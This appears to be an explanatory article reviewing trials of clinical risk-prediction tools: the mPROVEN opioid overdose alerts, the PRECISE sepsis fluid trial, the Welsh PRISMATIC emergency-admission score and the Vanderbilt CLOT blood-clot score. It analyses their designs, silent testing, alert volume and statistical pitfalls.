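About two-thirds of the expected gain from the prompts comes from naloxone. A positive result might therefore mainly reflect clinicians accepting a preselected order. The team plans a separate analysis that counts only filled prescriptions, which would be more convincing. Secondary outcomes include emergency visits and hospital stays, for overdose and for any cause.

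The main analysis is by intention to treat. It uses ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how much the prompts change a patient's odds of a higher score, and it allows for differences between practices. The team will first compare the flag and prompts with usual care, and will test the other pairs of arms only if that difference is statistically significant. For this first comparison, the team calculated 81% power, assuming an average of eight patients per practice and an intraclass correlation of 0.01. These assumptions give a design effect of 1.07, so randomizing practices instead of individual patients requires only about 7% more patients.

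The trial is much too small to reliably compare the two versions of the tool. It would need about 2,100 patients per arm, even ignoring clustering, to detect a rise in the naloxone rate from 17.3% to 20.7% with 80% power, but it has about 270. Whether to interrupt clinicians is better studied in trials designed for that question, such as the one on suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics.

### Four months of silent testing

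Before the silent test, the team held four focus groups and six usability sessions with clinicians. It then ran the model and prompts in the background for four months at every UPMC primary care practice. The team checked the model's calibration and its fairness, meaning whether it performs equally well for different groups of patients. It also checked that the prompts fired correctly, counted them for each practice and confirmed that the outcome data arrived. The protocol doesn't report the counts.

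Calibration is hard to check in four months. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) recommends basing the length of a silent test on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Only patients scored in the first month could complete the three-month prediction period before the silent test ended. The team could follow the others afterward because the live test that came next covered only two practices.

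A bigger problem is that overdoses are rare. In *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a sister project at University of Florida Health that uses a similar model with the same percentile cutoff. They expect about 1 in 333 flagged patients to overdose within three months. At that rate, about six of 2,000 patients flagged in a silent test would overdose in that time, and chance alone could easily make that three or ten.

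Silent tests are better at finding faults in the data. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 paper from Stanford, reports that 12 models predicting laboratory results generally lost several percentage points of AUROC when they ran silently on live data. One likely reason was that some data in the research database were not available at the moment of prediction. The hydronephrosis model with the wrong image format was a more extreme case.

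Teams differ widely in what they check during silent tests. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported accuracy, far fewer compared the output with what had happened to patients, and relatively few discussed how people would use the tool. Silent tests have no formal guidelines, though an international group is writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

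Even a thorough silent test cannot show how staff will respond to a tool. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports how 13 primary care physicians responded when they discussed the Florida team's plans or tried a prototype. The team had considered a passive flag like the one in mPROVEN, but the physicians said that such flags cluttered the screen, lost their effect over time and repeated what they already saw in the state's prescription database. The team chose a pop-up instead.

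The physicians also pointed out that support staff often enter orders in advance. A pop-up during order entry would reach them instead of the physician, so the team moved it to the point where the physician signs. A silent test would have recorded the earlier pop-up as firing correctly. In mPROVEN, the naloxone prompt appears when someone enters an order, so the physician might not see it in any practice where support staff do this.

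The UPMC team studied clinicians' responses in a four-month live test that included interviews. The later trial enrolled 798 patients from 181 practices in 11 weeks, or about 4.4 per practice. At that rate, two average practices would see about 14 new flagged patients in four months, which is enough to find usability problems but too few to measure how often clinicians accept the prompts.

### Estimating alert volume

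A team can estimate alert volume before any test:

flagged visits per year = patients on the clinician's panel × share eligible for scoring × share of those flagged × visits per flagged patient per year

Dr. Lee, a hypothetical physician, has 1,500 patients, and 150 of them (10%) had an opioid prescription in the past year. A cutoff at the 92.5th percentile should flag 7.5% of those 150, or about 11 people. If each visits four times a year, Dr. Lee will see a flagged patient about 45 times a year, or nearly once a week.

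However, a cutoff set at a percentile of past patients' scores may flag a different share of current patients. Hong and colleagues expect the same cutoff to flag only about 1 in 50 patients with a prior opioid prescription, which would give Dr. Lee three flagged patients and 12 flagged visits a year. They estimate that each clinician in Florida will have at least one or two chances to use the alert in six months. A silent test counts how often the alert would actually appear.

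The number of prompts also depends on how Dr. Lee responds. If Dr. Lee accepts the naloxone prompt for all three patients at their first visits, it will not appear again for a year, so there would be only three naloxone prompts. If Dr. Lee dismisses it every time, there could be 12. Nobody can accept a prompt during a silent test, so the test may count more prompts than clinicians would see in live use.

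With so few alerts, alert fatigue is probably a smaller risk than forgetting that the tool exists. Dr. Lee would also struggle to learn from experience whether to trust it. If 1 in 333 flagged patients overdoses every three months, Dr. Lee would see an overdose among the three flagged patients about once every 28 years.

The Florida figures also suggest that the alert would miss most overdoses. Hong and colleagues give a baseline risk of 1 in 2,600 over three months, or about 38 overdoses among 100,000 patients with a prior opioid prescription. Only about six of those 38 patients would be among the 2,000 flagged. A lower cutoff would flag more of these patients but produce more alerts.

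The number of alerts is a more pressing problem in intensive care, where software may score every patient several times a day. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with staff before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If staff will accept only two, the team has to choose a cutoff that no more than 1.7% of scores exceed.

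A quiet period after each alert also reduces the number of alerts. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) tested quiet periods of 0, 12 and 24 hours by replaying past admissions to a children's intensive care unit. Such calculations can't show how many alerts staff will tolerate. *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking*, another 2026 paper, acknowledges this limitation of its own simulated alerts and recommends observing nurses and other clinicians.

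### PRECISE: building a whole trial from standard parts

PRECISE, a sepsis trial at six Emory hospitals, uses the record system to find, classify and randomize patients and to show the alert. Most patients with sepsis get fluid through a vein, either normal saline (salt water) or a balanced crystalloid, which is closer in composition to blood. Past trials in critically ill patients found no consistent difference in deaths between the two.

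The Emory team thinks the choice of fluid matters for one type of patient, Group D, who have low blood pressure but normal temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. Emory University (2024) announced that, in a secondary analysis of earlier trial data, balanced fluids lowered deaths in Group D by 15 percentage points. Subgroup effects that large often shrink when retested, so a new trial makes sense. Unlike a risk score, the tool picks out patients who may respond to a treatment.

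Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe the build in *Development to implementation to evaluation*. The process starts when a clinician orders normal saline. The system checks that the patient is an adult with a full set of vital signs and a blood culture order from the emergency department, a sign that someone suspects infection. It then calculates how far the patient is from the center of each of four groups:

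distance to a group = Σ ((x − m)/s − c)²

The sum covers temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and the two blood pressure readings. For each, x is the patient's value, m and s are the average and standard deviation used for scaling, and c is the group's center on that scale. For heart rate, m is 92.8 and s is 19.0. Group A's center is 1.27, or about 117 beats a minute, so an average heart rate adds 1.27², or 1.6, to the patient's distance from Group A. The patient belongs to the nearest group.

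If that is Group D, a random number generator in the system returns 1 for usual care or 2 for the alert. (The CLOT trial at Vanderbilt also hid its randomization in the record system.) For patients with a 2, the system suggests balanced fluids whenever a clinician orders saline in the emergency department, or in intensive care if the patient goes straight there. The clinician can keep the saline order but has to give a reason.

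The team ran the classification silently on 25 patients, repeated the calculation outside the system, and found a serious fault. Four patients had missing vital signs, which the system had replaced with zeros before classifying them. Because a zero counts as a very low blood pressure, this error could have pushed patients toward Group D. The team added rules to exclude anyone with a missing value, and a second check of 25 patients found no errors. The system still accepts impossible values if they are numbers.

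Another problem was that the first type of alert fired on saline orders inside standard order sets, which are ready-made lists of orders for common situations. The team worried about alert fatigue, so it switched to the type of alert that the record system uses to suggest substitute drugs. The team then tested the new alert on 15 simulated patients to confirm that it appeared only when it should.

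PRECISE started in June 2024, and a national shortage of intravenous fluids halted it from October 2024 to March 2025. By the time of the 2026 paper, the system had screened 361,522 emergency visits and randomized 2,012 patients, 1,030 of them to the alert. The alert had fired 1,378 times, and clinicians had canceled or dismissed it 26.3% of the time. Morrison and colleagues don't report how many patients received balanced fluids instead, or how many died. The primary outcome is death in the hospital within 30 days, according to the protocol, *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial* (2024).

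### What an embedded trial gains and misses

The greatest benefit is the labor saved. Even at one minute per visit, a person would need about 6,000 hours to screen as many visits as PRECISE did. Other teams automate only the screening. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Yale that identifies emergency patients who may be eligible for a trial of opioid addiction treatment.

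Embedding a trial in the record system also makes its sample more representative. Ethics boards waived individual consent for both mPROVEN and PRECISE because they judged the risk minimal, so the samples aren't limited to people who agree to join. The record supplies outcomes for nearly everyone without questionnaires or follow-up calls.

But the data include only what is in the record. If Robert overdoses and an ambulance takes him to a hospital outside UPMC, the overdose will probably be missing from mPROVEN's data. In an emergency, a doctor may ask for saline aloud, which doesn't trigger the PRECISE alert. mPROVEN also depends on the software staying the same. An unexpected change to UPMC's record system in September 2025 forced the team to shorten its main follow-up from six months to four. Morrison and colleagues warn that complex models may not fit into the simple scoring rules they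 used, and that hospitals with other record systems can't copy their setup.

Neither trial measures staff opinion as an outcome. Clinicians in PRECISE must give a reason if they keep the saline, and those in mPROVEN are asked for one before risky prescribing. But clinicians can dismiss an mPROVEN prompt without explanation, and Morrison and colleagues report only how many alerts clinicians dismissed. That count includes both sound decisions, such as keeping saline for a patient with a brain injury, and dismissals made out of irritation at the alert.

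The Florida project collects more of this information. Its pop-up offers reasons such as "patient has naloxone" and "patient declined," and the team will ask clinicians in interviews whether the alert identifies the right patients and appears at the right time. However, the project has no control group, because managers wanted every clinic to start together. If prescribing changes, the team will have good evidence of what clinicians thought of the alert but weak evidence that it caused the change. mPROVEN could add a short clinician questionnaire with little extra work, since the record system already lists who saw the prompts.

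## An emergency-admission score in Welsh general practice

Between March 2013 and February 2014, 32 general practices in south Wales gained access to PRISM, a score that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. GPs were meant to identify the patients at highest risk and care for them well enough to keep them out of hospital. But *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports that emergency admissions increased.

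The PRISMATIC trial covered 230,099 patients. Unlike mPROVEN and PRECISE, it has reported patient outcomes, and the team also interviewed staff before and after PRISM's launch. There is strong evidence that staff rarely used PRISM. The evidence that it raised admissions is weak, mainly because of how the team compared the periods with and without it.

### The score and the rollout

PRISM's developers used the anonymized records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population, and kept the 37 variables that predicted admission best. These cover past hospital and GP care and the deprivation of the area where the patient lives. Every month the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and sorts the practice's patients into four groups. The trial protocol, by Hutchings, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive risk stratification model*, describes a different kind of care for each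 group:

| Risk group | Share of the practice's patients | Average score | Intended care | Share of emergency admissions before PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest 80% | 4 | Prevention and health promotion | 42% |
| 2 | Next 15% | 11 | Support for self-care | 28% |
| 3 | Next 4.5% | 26 | Disease management | 22% |
| 4 | Top 0.5% | 61 | Individual case management | 7% |

The last column is calculated from admission counts in the full trial report, *Predictive risk stratification model* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018). It shows that a practice can achieve little by concentrating on the top group, group 4. About one emergency admission in five is thought to be avoidable. If practices had prevented a fifth of the admissions in group 4 and none elsewhere, total admissions would have fallen by 1.3%.

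PRISM's C statistic was 0.749, similar to that of other admission scores. It underestimated risk in the top group, group 4. The scores of 250 patients in that group implied 121 admissions in a year, but there were 186. Because PRISM ranks patients within their own practice, the cutoffs for each group varied between practices. A score of 20 was enough to put a patient in the top group at one practice, while a patient who scored 60 at another was in group 3.

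The team invited all 77 practices in one health board, and 32 volunteered. It grouped them into 11 clusters of neighboring practices for a stepped-wedge trial and randomized the order in which they would get PRISM. The practices of two "GP champions," local GPs whom the team paid to train and advise their colleagues, were not randomized and went first.

Each practice received the software, a training session, a 25-page handbook and access to a help desk. The trainers suggested home visits, early appointments and team meetings for patients at risk, but practices could use PRISM however they liked. Some practices started late, but the analysis used their planned start dates, in keeping with intention to treat.

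### Hopes before launch, logins afterward

Before launch, the team held focus groups and interviews with 44 GPs, managers and nurses from all 32 practices. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) recall in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* that some called PRISM a "golden goose" because it might both help patients and reduce demand on the health service. But staff also wondered whether the score would find anyone they did not already know about, and whether community services could look after the patients it found.

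Over the rest of the trial, 58 staff registered to use PRISM and logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice. One GP champion's practice accounted for 29 of those logins. Snooks and colleagues report that in 15 of the other 31 practices, only a practice manager or administrator logged in.

More people saw the scores than the logs recorded, because most practices printed a list of patients and passed it around. Even so, these practices had volunteered for the trial, and their early enthusiasm was a poor predictor of how much they would use the tool.

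### Why practices used PRISM, and why they stopped

Evans and colleagues interviewed GPs and managers at 18 of the practices a few months after launch and again at the end of the trial. They organized the answers using Normalization Process Theory, which describes how a new way of working becomes routine or fails to. The theory divides the process into four parts: understanding what the innovation is for (coherence), deciding to commit to it (cognitive participation), doing the work it requires (collective action) and judging whether it is worthwhile (reflexive monitoring).

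Coherence was not the problem. GPs already used scores for heart disease and blood clots, and they grasped the purpose of PRISM easily.

Practices committed to PRISM mainly for money. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) pays British practices for meeting set targets. From April 2013 to March 2014, the Welsh version rewarded practices for listing the 5% of patients at significant risk of emergency admission, writing a care plan for at least a tenth of them and holding four review meetings. The health board encouraged practices to use PRISM for this, and one GP called it "a useful tool to achieve points."

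PRISM was awkward to use. It ran on a separate website with no link to the practice's own records, so a GP who wanted to know why 53 patients had high scores had to look up much of the information by hand. Staff also had trouble with locked passwords and slow broadband. Practices discussed the printed list at a meeting or, if the payment deadline was close, divided it among the GPs. A few added a pop-up to the records of high-risk patients so that receptionists would offer them early appointments.

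Most changes in care were small, such as an extra review, a home visit or a new dose. One practice prepared emergency drug packs for weekends. More than half of those interviewed said that GP shortages or other demands on their time limited what they could do. Everyone interviewed found it hard to plan care in advance when their daily routine was responding to whoever was ill.

Most interviewees later doubted that PRISM had affected admissions. They already knew most of the patients in the highest-risk group, and community services had little to offer those patients. One GP described "almost no response from district nursing." Some thought patients at medium risk had more to gain, but the payments led practices to focus on the top 0.5%. By the second interview the payments had ended, and staff at only two practices said they were still using PRISM.

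The theory is useful here because it separates understanding a tool from committing to it, a distinction lost in questions such as "Do you find this useful?" But it only sorts explanations under four headings, which would probably fit most failed launches. It can't show whether better software or more district nurses would have kept practices using PRISM.

The payments led busy practices to use the tool, but they were tied to lists, plans and meetings, which is what practices delivered. A team that measures adoption while an incentive is running will therefore overestimate later use, unless the incentive is permanent.

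### The published results

The team compared each patient's use of health services before and after the planned launch date, with adjustments for factors such as age, deprivation and PRISM score. Most patients had no emergency admissions and a few had many, so the main analysis used the logarithm of one plus the patient's annual rate. This table gives both that analysis and the one in ordinary units, for all patients together:

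| Outcome per patient per year | Difference on the log scale (95% interval) | Difference in ordinary units (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) | 0.005 (−0.007 to 0.016) |
| Emergency department attendances | 0.030 (0.028 to 0.032) | 0.006 (−0.005 to 0.016) |
| Outpatient visits | 0.055 (0.051 to 0.058) | 0.035 (−0.014 to 0.085) |
| Days with GP activity | 0.011 (0.007 to 0.014) | 0.139 (0.032 to 0.246) |
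| Days in hospital | 0.029 (0.026 to 0.031) | −0.010 (−0.051 to 0.031) |

Snooks and colleagues describe the log-scale results as increases of 1% in emergency admissions, 3% in emergency department attendances and 5% in outpatient visits. They estimate that health care cost £76 more per patient per year with PRISM (95% interval £46 to £106), although PRISM itself cost about 12 pence. Death rates did not clearly differ, at 9.25 per 1,000 patients per year with PRISM and 9.58 without.

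Questionnaires from 1,403 patients gave mixed results. Satisfaction was 0.07 points lower with PRISM (0.02 to 0.13), from an average of 4.27. The mental health score was 0.7 points lower, but the interval just included zero (−1.5 to 0.03). The physical health score was 1.5 points higher (0.8 to 2.2), which Snooks and colleagues count as an improvement.

That last result is suspect. Higher scores on this questionnaire should mean better health, yet patients in the lowest-risk group averaged about 35 and those in the highest-risk group about 44, which would mean that the patients most likely to need a hospital were the physically healthiest. The scale may have been reversed by mistake, in which case physical health got worse. A combined measure of quality of life showed no difference.

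### Did admissions really rise?

The log-scale intervals are far from zero, but the average patient spent 226 days in the control phase and 364 days in the phase with PRISM. The team converted each patient's admissions to an annual rate before taking the logarithm, but this does not solve the problem of unequal phase lengths.

Suppose 1,000 patients have 100 emergency admissions a year, nobody has more than one in either phase, and PRISM changes nothing. In 226 days, 62 patients are admitted. Each has an annual rate of 365/226, or about 1.6, and ln(1 + 1.6) is about 0.96, so the average logarithm across all 1,000 patients is 0.0595. In 364 days, 100 patients are admitted, each with an annual rate of 1.0 and a logarithm of 0.69, and the average is 0.0693. The average rises by 16% even though the admission rate hasn't changed.

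In PRISMATIC, the average rose by 17% for admissions, from 0.0566 to 0.0664, and by 18% for emergency department attendances. Phase length alone could therefore account for nearly all of both published increases.

The results in ordinary units do not have this flaw, and their interval for emergency admissions includes zero, running from about 4% fewer admissions to 10% more. They have a different weakness, because a patient who is admitted once and dies ten days into a phase counts as having 36 admissions a year. A simpler measure divides all admissions in each phase by all the time patients spent in it. This gives 0.102 admissions per patient per year before PRISM and 0.105 after, a rise of about 2% before adjusting for season, background trend or the deaths of some of the sickest patients.

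Other published figures exaggerate the increase more. *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions*, a plain-English summary from the trial's funder, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), reports that 7.1% of patients had an emergency admission with PRISM and 4.7% without. But if 4.7% of patients are admitted in 226 days, about 7.5% would be admitted in 364 days at the same rate.

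NIHR also quotes an odds ratio of 1.71 for the highest-risk group. The model that produced it adjusted only for the PRISM score, because the team removed any factor that was not statistically significant, including phase length.

### Time trends and the payment scheme

In PRISMATIC, as in other stepped-wedge trials, the phase with the tool came after the control phase. The midpoints of the two phases were about ten months apart. If admissions were rising by 5% a year for unrelated reasons, a tool with no effect would appear to raise them by 4%. One Welsh health manager told the team that emergency admissions were rising by 8 to 10% a year. The average control phase also ran from February to mid-September, so it missed the autumn and most of the winter.

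The usual remedy is a model like this one:

outcome = practice effect + month effect + tool effect (only in months when the practice has the tool)

Practices still waiting for the tool show what would have happened in a given month without it. If emergency admissions rise in January, they rise in these practices too, so the model attributes the rise to the month rather than the tool. This comparison is impossible once every practice has the tool. In PRISMATIC, that happened at the end of February 2014, so about seven of the average patient's twelve months with PRISM had no control practices.

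The team also reduced each patient's record to one figure per phase instead of analyzing the data month by month. It adjusted for season and trend with summary scores, but dropped a score from a model if it was not statistically significant. The 5% rise in outpatient visits was not adjusted for trend, and the 3% rise in emergency department attendances was not adjusted for season.

The cost result is especially sensitive to such choices. The difference per patient was £14 before adjustment (£1,535 versus £1,548) and £76 after.

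The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the model allowed for permanent differences between practices but not for local changes over time. When a practice loses a GP or a virus spreads through its area, use of services changes across all its patients at once. With only 11 clusters switching at different times, a few such events could greatly affect the results.

The payment scheme also complicates the result. Practices received the money throughout the trial but did not have to review high-risk patients until they had PRISM. The score and the paid reviews therefore started together, and Snooks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two. The combination was realistic, since such tools usually ran alongside incentives in Britain. But about half of the average patient's time in the PRISM phase came after the payments stopped, when most practices had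 stopped using the tool, and this would have diluted any effect of the combination.

### Could 260 logins affect a whole population?

The number of logins does not rule out an effect. Practices recorded about 23,000 emergency admissions in the PRISM phase, so a 1% rise would be about 230 admissions, or one extra per practice every seven weeks. A single printed list could produce that increase in a practice if it led GPs to visit a few dozen frail patients.

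Most practices reviewed only the top 0.5% of patients by risk, but the log-scale analysis found more admissions in every risk group, including the 80% of patients at lowest risk. Outpatient visits rose mainly in groups 1 and 2, the only groups where the rise in cost was statistically significant. Increases among patients who were not reviewed look more like effects of phase length, season or trend than of PRISM.

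In the higher-risk groups, 3 and 4, emergency admissions were higher on the log scale but lower in ordinary units. For group 4, the log-scale difference was 0.110 (0.040 to 0.179), but patients had 0.063 fewer admissions a year, with an interval from 1.2 fewer to 1.1 more.

The two results can differ in direction and both be correct, because a logarithm gives less weight to patients with many admissions. If one patient goes from ten admissions to four while three others go from none to one, total admissions fall from ten to seven but the average logarithm rises. The total matters to a hospital that needs free beds. In this trial, though, phase length by itself pushes the log-scale result upward, and the interval in ordinary units is too wide to show much.

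In a direct count, admissions in group 4 fell slightly, from 1.57 per patient per year to 1.50. The main difficulty in interpreting this fall is regression to the mean. The team assigned patients to groups by their scores at the start of the trial, and some scored high because they had just been through an unusually bad period. Such patients tend to improve without help, which could hide an increase caused by PRISM.

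### More attention, more admissions

Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM and the payments made GPs aware of unmet needs and more willing to send patients to hospital. One GP said that after the practice invited some patients in to write care plans, "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell."

Evans and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations. Patients who received extra contact may have become more worried about their health and sought emergency care themselves. GPs may also have had less time for other patients, some of whom then went to hospital. The second explanation could account for a rise among low-risk patients, but reviewing a few dozen people per practice over a few weeks seems too little work to have caused it.

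The records give little support to the main explanation. If GPs were paying more attention to the highest-risk patients, those patients should have had more days with recorded GP activity, but the number fell from 79 a year to 67. Regression to the mean may also partly explain this fall, and a thorough home visit counts as only one day. One GP's account shows that a review can lead to an admission, but the trial did not record how often this happened.

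The risk still matters for any tool that prompts staff to look for health problems. Finding more illness creates more work, and if a hospital bed is the only service available, the patient may be admitted. Admission can help some patients, such as someone whose pneumonia a GP discovers during a planned review, even though it counts as a failure in a trial whose primary outcome is emergency admissions. But an admission that brings no benefit is harmful, because a hospital stay is disruptive and can leave older people less independent.

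A trial could distinguish the two only by recording who requested each admission, whether a review had prompted it and what treatment the patient received. PRISMATIC used only linked routine data, which were enough to count admissions in a very large population but not to explain them.

### Other British evaluations

The trial found no sign that PRISM reduced admissions, but it could easily have missed the 1.3% fall that was realistic for a tool aimed at the 0.5% of patients at highest risk. Other British studies also found little benefit from the care that such scores are meant to trigger. Snooks and colleagues cite a controlled before-and-after study in England that found no evidence of benefit from team-based case management for patients identified by risk tools. A study of "virtual wards," which offered hospital-style care at home to high-risk patients, found no reduction in emergency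 admissions. Neither study randomized patients or practices.

England nevertheless committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a scheme in which practices identified high-risk patients and managed their care. More than 95% of practices took part, and most of them used a risk score. A planned national evaluation never took place. Admission scores were still available to practices across much of the United Kingdom in 2021, when Evans and colleagues published their interviews.

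## A blood-clot score for hospitalized children at Vanderbilt

The score tested in the CLOT trial (Children's Likelihood of Thrombosis), at Monroe Carell Jr. Children's Hospital at Vanderbilt in Nashville, was harder to ignore than PRISM, which Welsh GPs could ignore by not logging in. When a child's score was high, a hematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) could phone or visit the child's doctors and recommend a drug to prevent blood clots. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors followed only 25.8% of these recommendations and that the tool did not reduce clots.

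The investigators mainly blame the refusals. Their own figures suggest that the trial would probably have failed even if doctors had followed every recommendation.

### The score and the phone call

The trial concerned clots that form in the veins during a hospital stay. In *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children*, Faustino and Raffini (2017) reported a rate of 34 to 58 per 10,000 admissions. The main cause is a central line, a catheter that runs into a large vein. A child with a clot typically needs injections twice a day for about three months, according to Vanderbilt Health, and may have swelling and pain for years.

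The model uses 11 variables from the electronic health record: age, cancer, a previous clot, surgery, a central line, a cardiology consultation, an infectious disease consultation, whether staff measured blood gases, and three blood test results. According to Healio's *AI model could help identify children at higher risk for blood clots* (2024), the strongest predictors were a previous clot, which multiplied the odds of a new one by 8.6, a central line (4.9) and a cardiology consultation (4.2). Some of the 11 variables reflect how worried the doctors already are, rather than causes of clots. For example, doctors order blood gas tests for very sick children.

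Many children lacked some of the test results. Lactate, for example, was missing for 65% of hospitalizations. The software filled each gap with a typical value, which is much safer than filling it with zero, as was done in PRECISE, where patients were misclassified as a result.

The system calculated a score at admission and every day after. Children counted as high-risk once their predicted probability of a clot reached 2.5%. Walker, French and colleagues (2022) explain in the trial protocol, *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*, that they chose this threshold from the spread of scores in an earlier group of patients. They wanted to identify most children who would develop a clot and leave out most who would not. They did not describe weighing the benefit of the drug against the risk of bleeding.

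When a doctor ordered an admission, a hidden advisory in the record system drew a random number that assigned the child to the tool or to usual care. Children who were admitted again were randomized again. From November 2020 to January 2022, the system randomized 17,838 hospitalizations. The team excluded those in which the child was already taking a blood thinner, leaving 17,427.

Randomizing individual children risked contamination, since the same doctors treated children in both groups. The team accepted this risk because doctors held strong opinions about the drugs, and randomizing by ward could have put most of the skeptics in one group. Contamination was probably small. Children received preventive blood thinners in 231 hospitalizations with the tool and 154 without it, a difference of 77, which is close to the 74 hospitalizations in which doctors followed a recommendation.

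Before the trial, the team asked the hospital's pediatricians how they wanted to receive the advice. The pediatricians doubted that colleagues would act on an on-screen alert without hearing from a hematologist, so the team had its own hematologists check each high-risk child's record for reasons not to treat, speak to the doctors directly and leave a note in the record. The hematologists did not disclose the score, but they would discuss what had raised it if a doctor asked.

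A hospital copying the program would need a hematologist's time as well as the software. The number of calls was modest, at slightly less than one recommendation per weekday, but the team did not include staff workload among its outcomes.

### Clot rates with and without the tool

Clots occurred in 58 of 8,710 hospitalizations with usual care (0.7%) and 77 of 8,717 with the tool (0.9%). That is 2.2 more clots per 1,000 hospitalizations with the tool (95% interval, 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more). Death rates were similar, at 1.5% with usual care and 1.4% with the tool.

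The higher rate with the tool is probably due to chance. Phone calls about treatment can't explain the excess, though doctors who hear that a child is at high risk might order more scans and find more clots, much as GPs in Wales may have found more illness. Of the 77 clots in the group with the tool, 61 occurred in children for whom the hematologists had not recommended treatment, which is more than the control group's total of 58.

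The model performed reasonably well. Walker and colleagues measured its accuracy only in the control group, where the hematologists did not intervene. The C statistic was 0.799 (0.725 to 0.856), lower than the 0.904 in earlier validation. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity 90%. A model with that sensitivity and specificity would usually have a C statistic of about 0.88 or more, so the team may have calculated these measures from different scores. For sensitivity, they counted a child as flagged if the score reached 2.5% on any day, while the C statistic may be based on a single score, such as the one at admission.

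The tool clearly separated children by risk. In the control group, 5.4% of high-risk hospitalizations involved a clot (50 of 932), compared with 0.1% of the others (8 of 7,778).

### From 974 high-risk hospitalizations to 74 treated

In the group with the tool, 974 hospitalizations reached the 2.5% threshold, and the hematologists reviewed 490 of them. It is unclear why the other half went unreviewed. Walker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reviews on weekends and holidays, but these make up only about 30% of days, and a child flagged on Saturday could still be in the hospital, and still high-risk, on Monday.

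The hematologists ruled out treatment in 203 of the 490 because the child was very premature, had poor kidney function or a raised risk of bleeding, or was about to have major surgery or go home. They recommended treatment in the other 287, and doctors started it in 74 of those.

A simple calculation shows how much each of these losses mattered:

clots prevented = children treated × clot risk without treatment × share of clots the drug prevents

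The table shows what to expect if the drug prevents every clot and untreated children have the 5.4% risk seen in the control group. The last column is the number of clots prevented divided by all 8,717 hospitalizations with the tool, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

| If doctors had treated | Hospitalizations | Clots prevented | Reduction per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every high-risk child | 974 | 52 | 6.0 |
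| Every child reviewed | 490 | 26 | 3.0 |
| Every child with a recommendation | 287 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Only those they did treat | 74 | 4 | 0.5 |

The team designed the trial to have 80% power to detect a fall from 10 clots per 1,000 to 5.95, a reduction of 4.05. Even if every child for whom the hematologists recommended a drug had received one that worked perfectly, the rate would have fallen by less than half that much. Detecting a reduction of 1.8 per 1,000 from the control group's actual rate would take about 29,000 hospitalizations in each group, and detecting a reduction of 0.5 would take nearly half a million.

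Real blood thinners don't prevent every clot. If one prevents half of them, every figure in the last two columns halves, and the 74 treated children account for a reduction of about 0.2 per 1,000. To reach 4.05, doctors would have had to treat all 974 high-risk children, including those likely to bleed, with a drug that prevents two-thirds of clots.

The calculation also assumes that the 287 children had average risk for the high-risk group. This seems about right, since 16 of them developed clots and the table predicts 15 without treatment. The assumption that treatment could always have started in time is less safe. Some of the unreviewed children may have developed a clot before anyone could have called, so the first two rows are probably too optimistic. The calculation leaves out any benefit from steps other than the drug.

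Walker and colleagues make a good case that refused recommendations were the largest single loss. Full acceptance would have nearly quadrupled the number of children treated, from 74 to 287, whereas reviewing every high-risk child would only have doubled it. Even if every high-risk child had been reviewed and every recommendation accepted, doctors would have treated about 570 children, and a perfectly effective drug would have prevented 3.5 clots per 1,000, which is short of the target.

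The investigators suggest two other causes. The doses may have been too low, which is plausible. Doctors may also have responded to the call by removing a central line sooner or getting the child moving, instead of prescribing. But those changes should have lowered the clot rate in the group with the tool, so they could hide a benefit only if doctors made the same changes for children in the control group.

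### Why treated children had more clots

Clots occurred in 9.5% of the high-risk children whose doctors followed the recommendation (7 of 74), 4.2% of those whose doctors refused it (9 of 213) and 5.4% of high-risk children in the control group. This is an as-treated comparison, which groups patients by the care they received. At first sight, the blood thinner appears to have caused clots.

Chance is part of the explanation. With seven clots among 74 children, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%, which includes the control group's rate.

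Doctors also chose whom to treat, and they were probably more willing to treat the sickest children. Trialists call this confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. It can make a useful drug look harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of the 287 children face a long stay and a 12% clot risk, while the other 187 will leave soon and have a 3% risk. Doctors treat 50 of the first group and 24 of the second, and the drug prevents a quarter of clots. The clot rate is then 6.8% among treated children and 5.1% among the rest, even though the drug lowered the risk for every child who took it.

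Doctors' reasons for refusing in CLOT fit this pattern. They often declined because the child was about to go home or have the central line removed. A child who goes home soon has little time to develop a clot in the hospital, and the trial counted only clots found there.

After Walker and colleagues adjusted for each child's highest score before diagnosis, the odds of a clot were 1.58 times as high in treated children as in the control group, but the interval ran from 0.62 to 3.50. The adjustment can't remove all of the bias, because doctors can see risks that the score omits, such as obesity or immobility.

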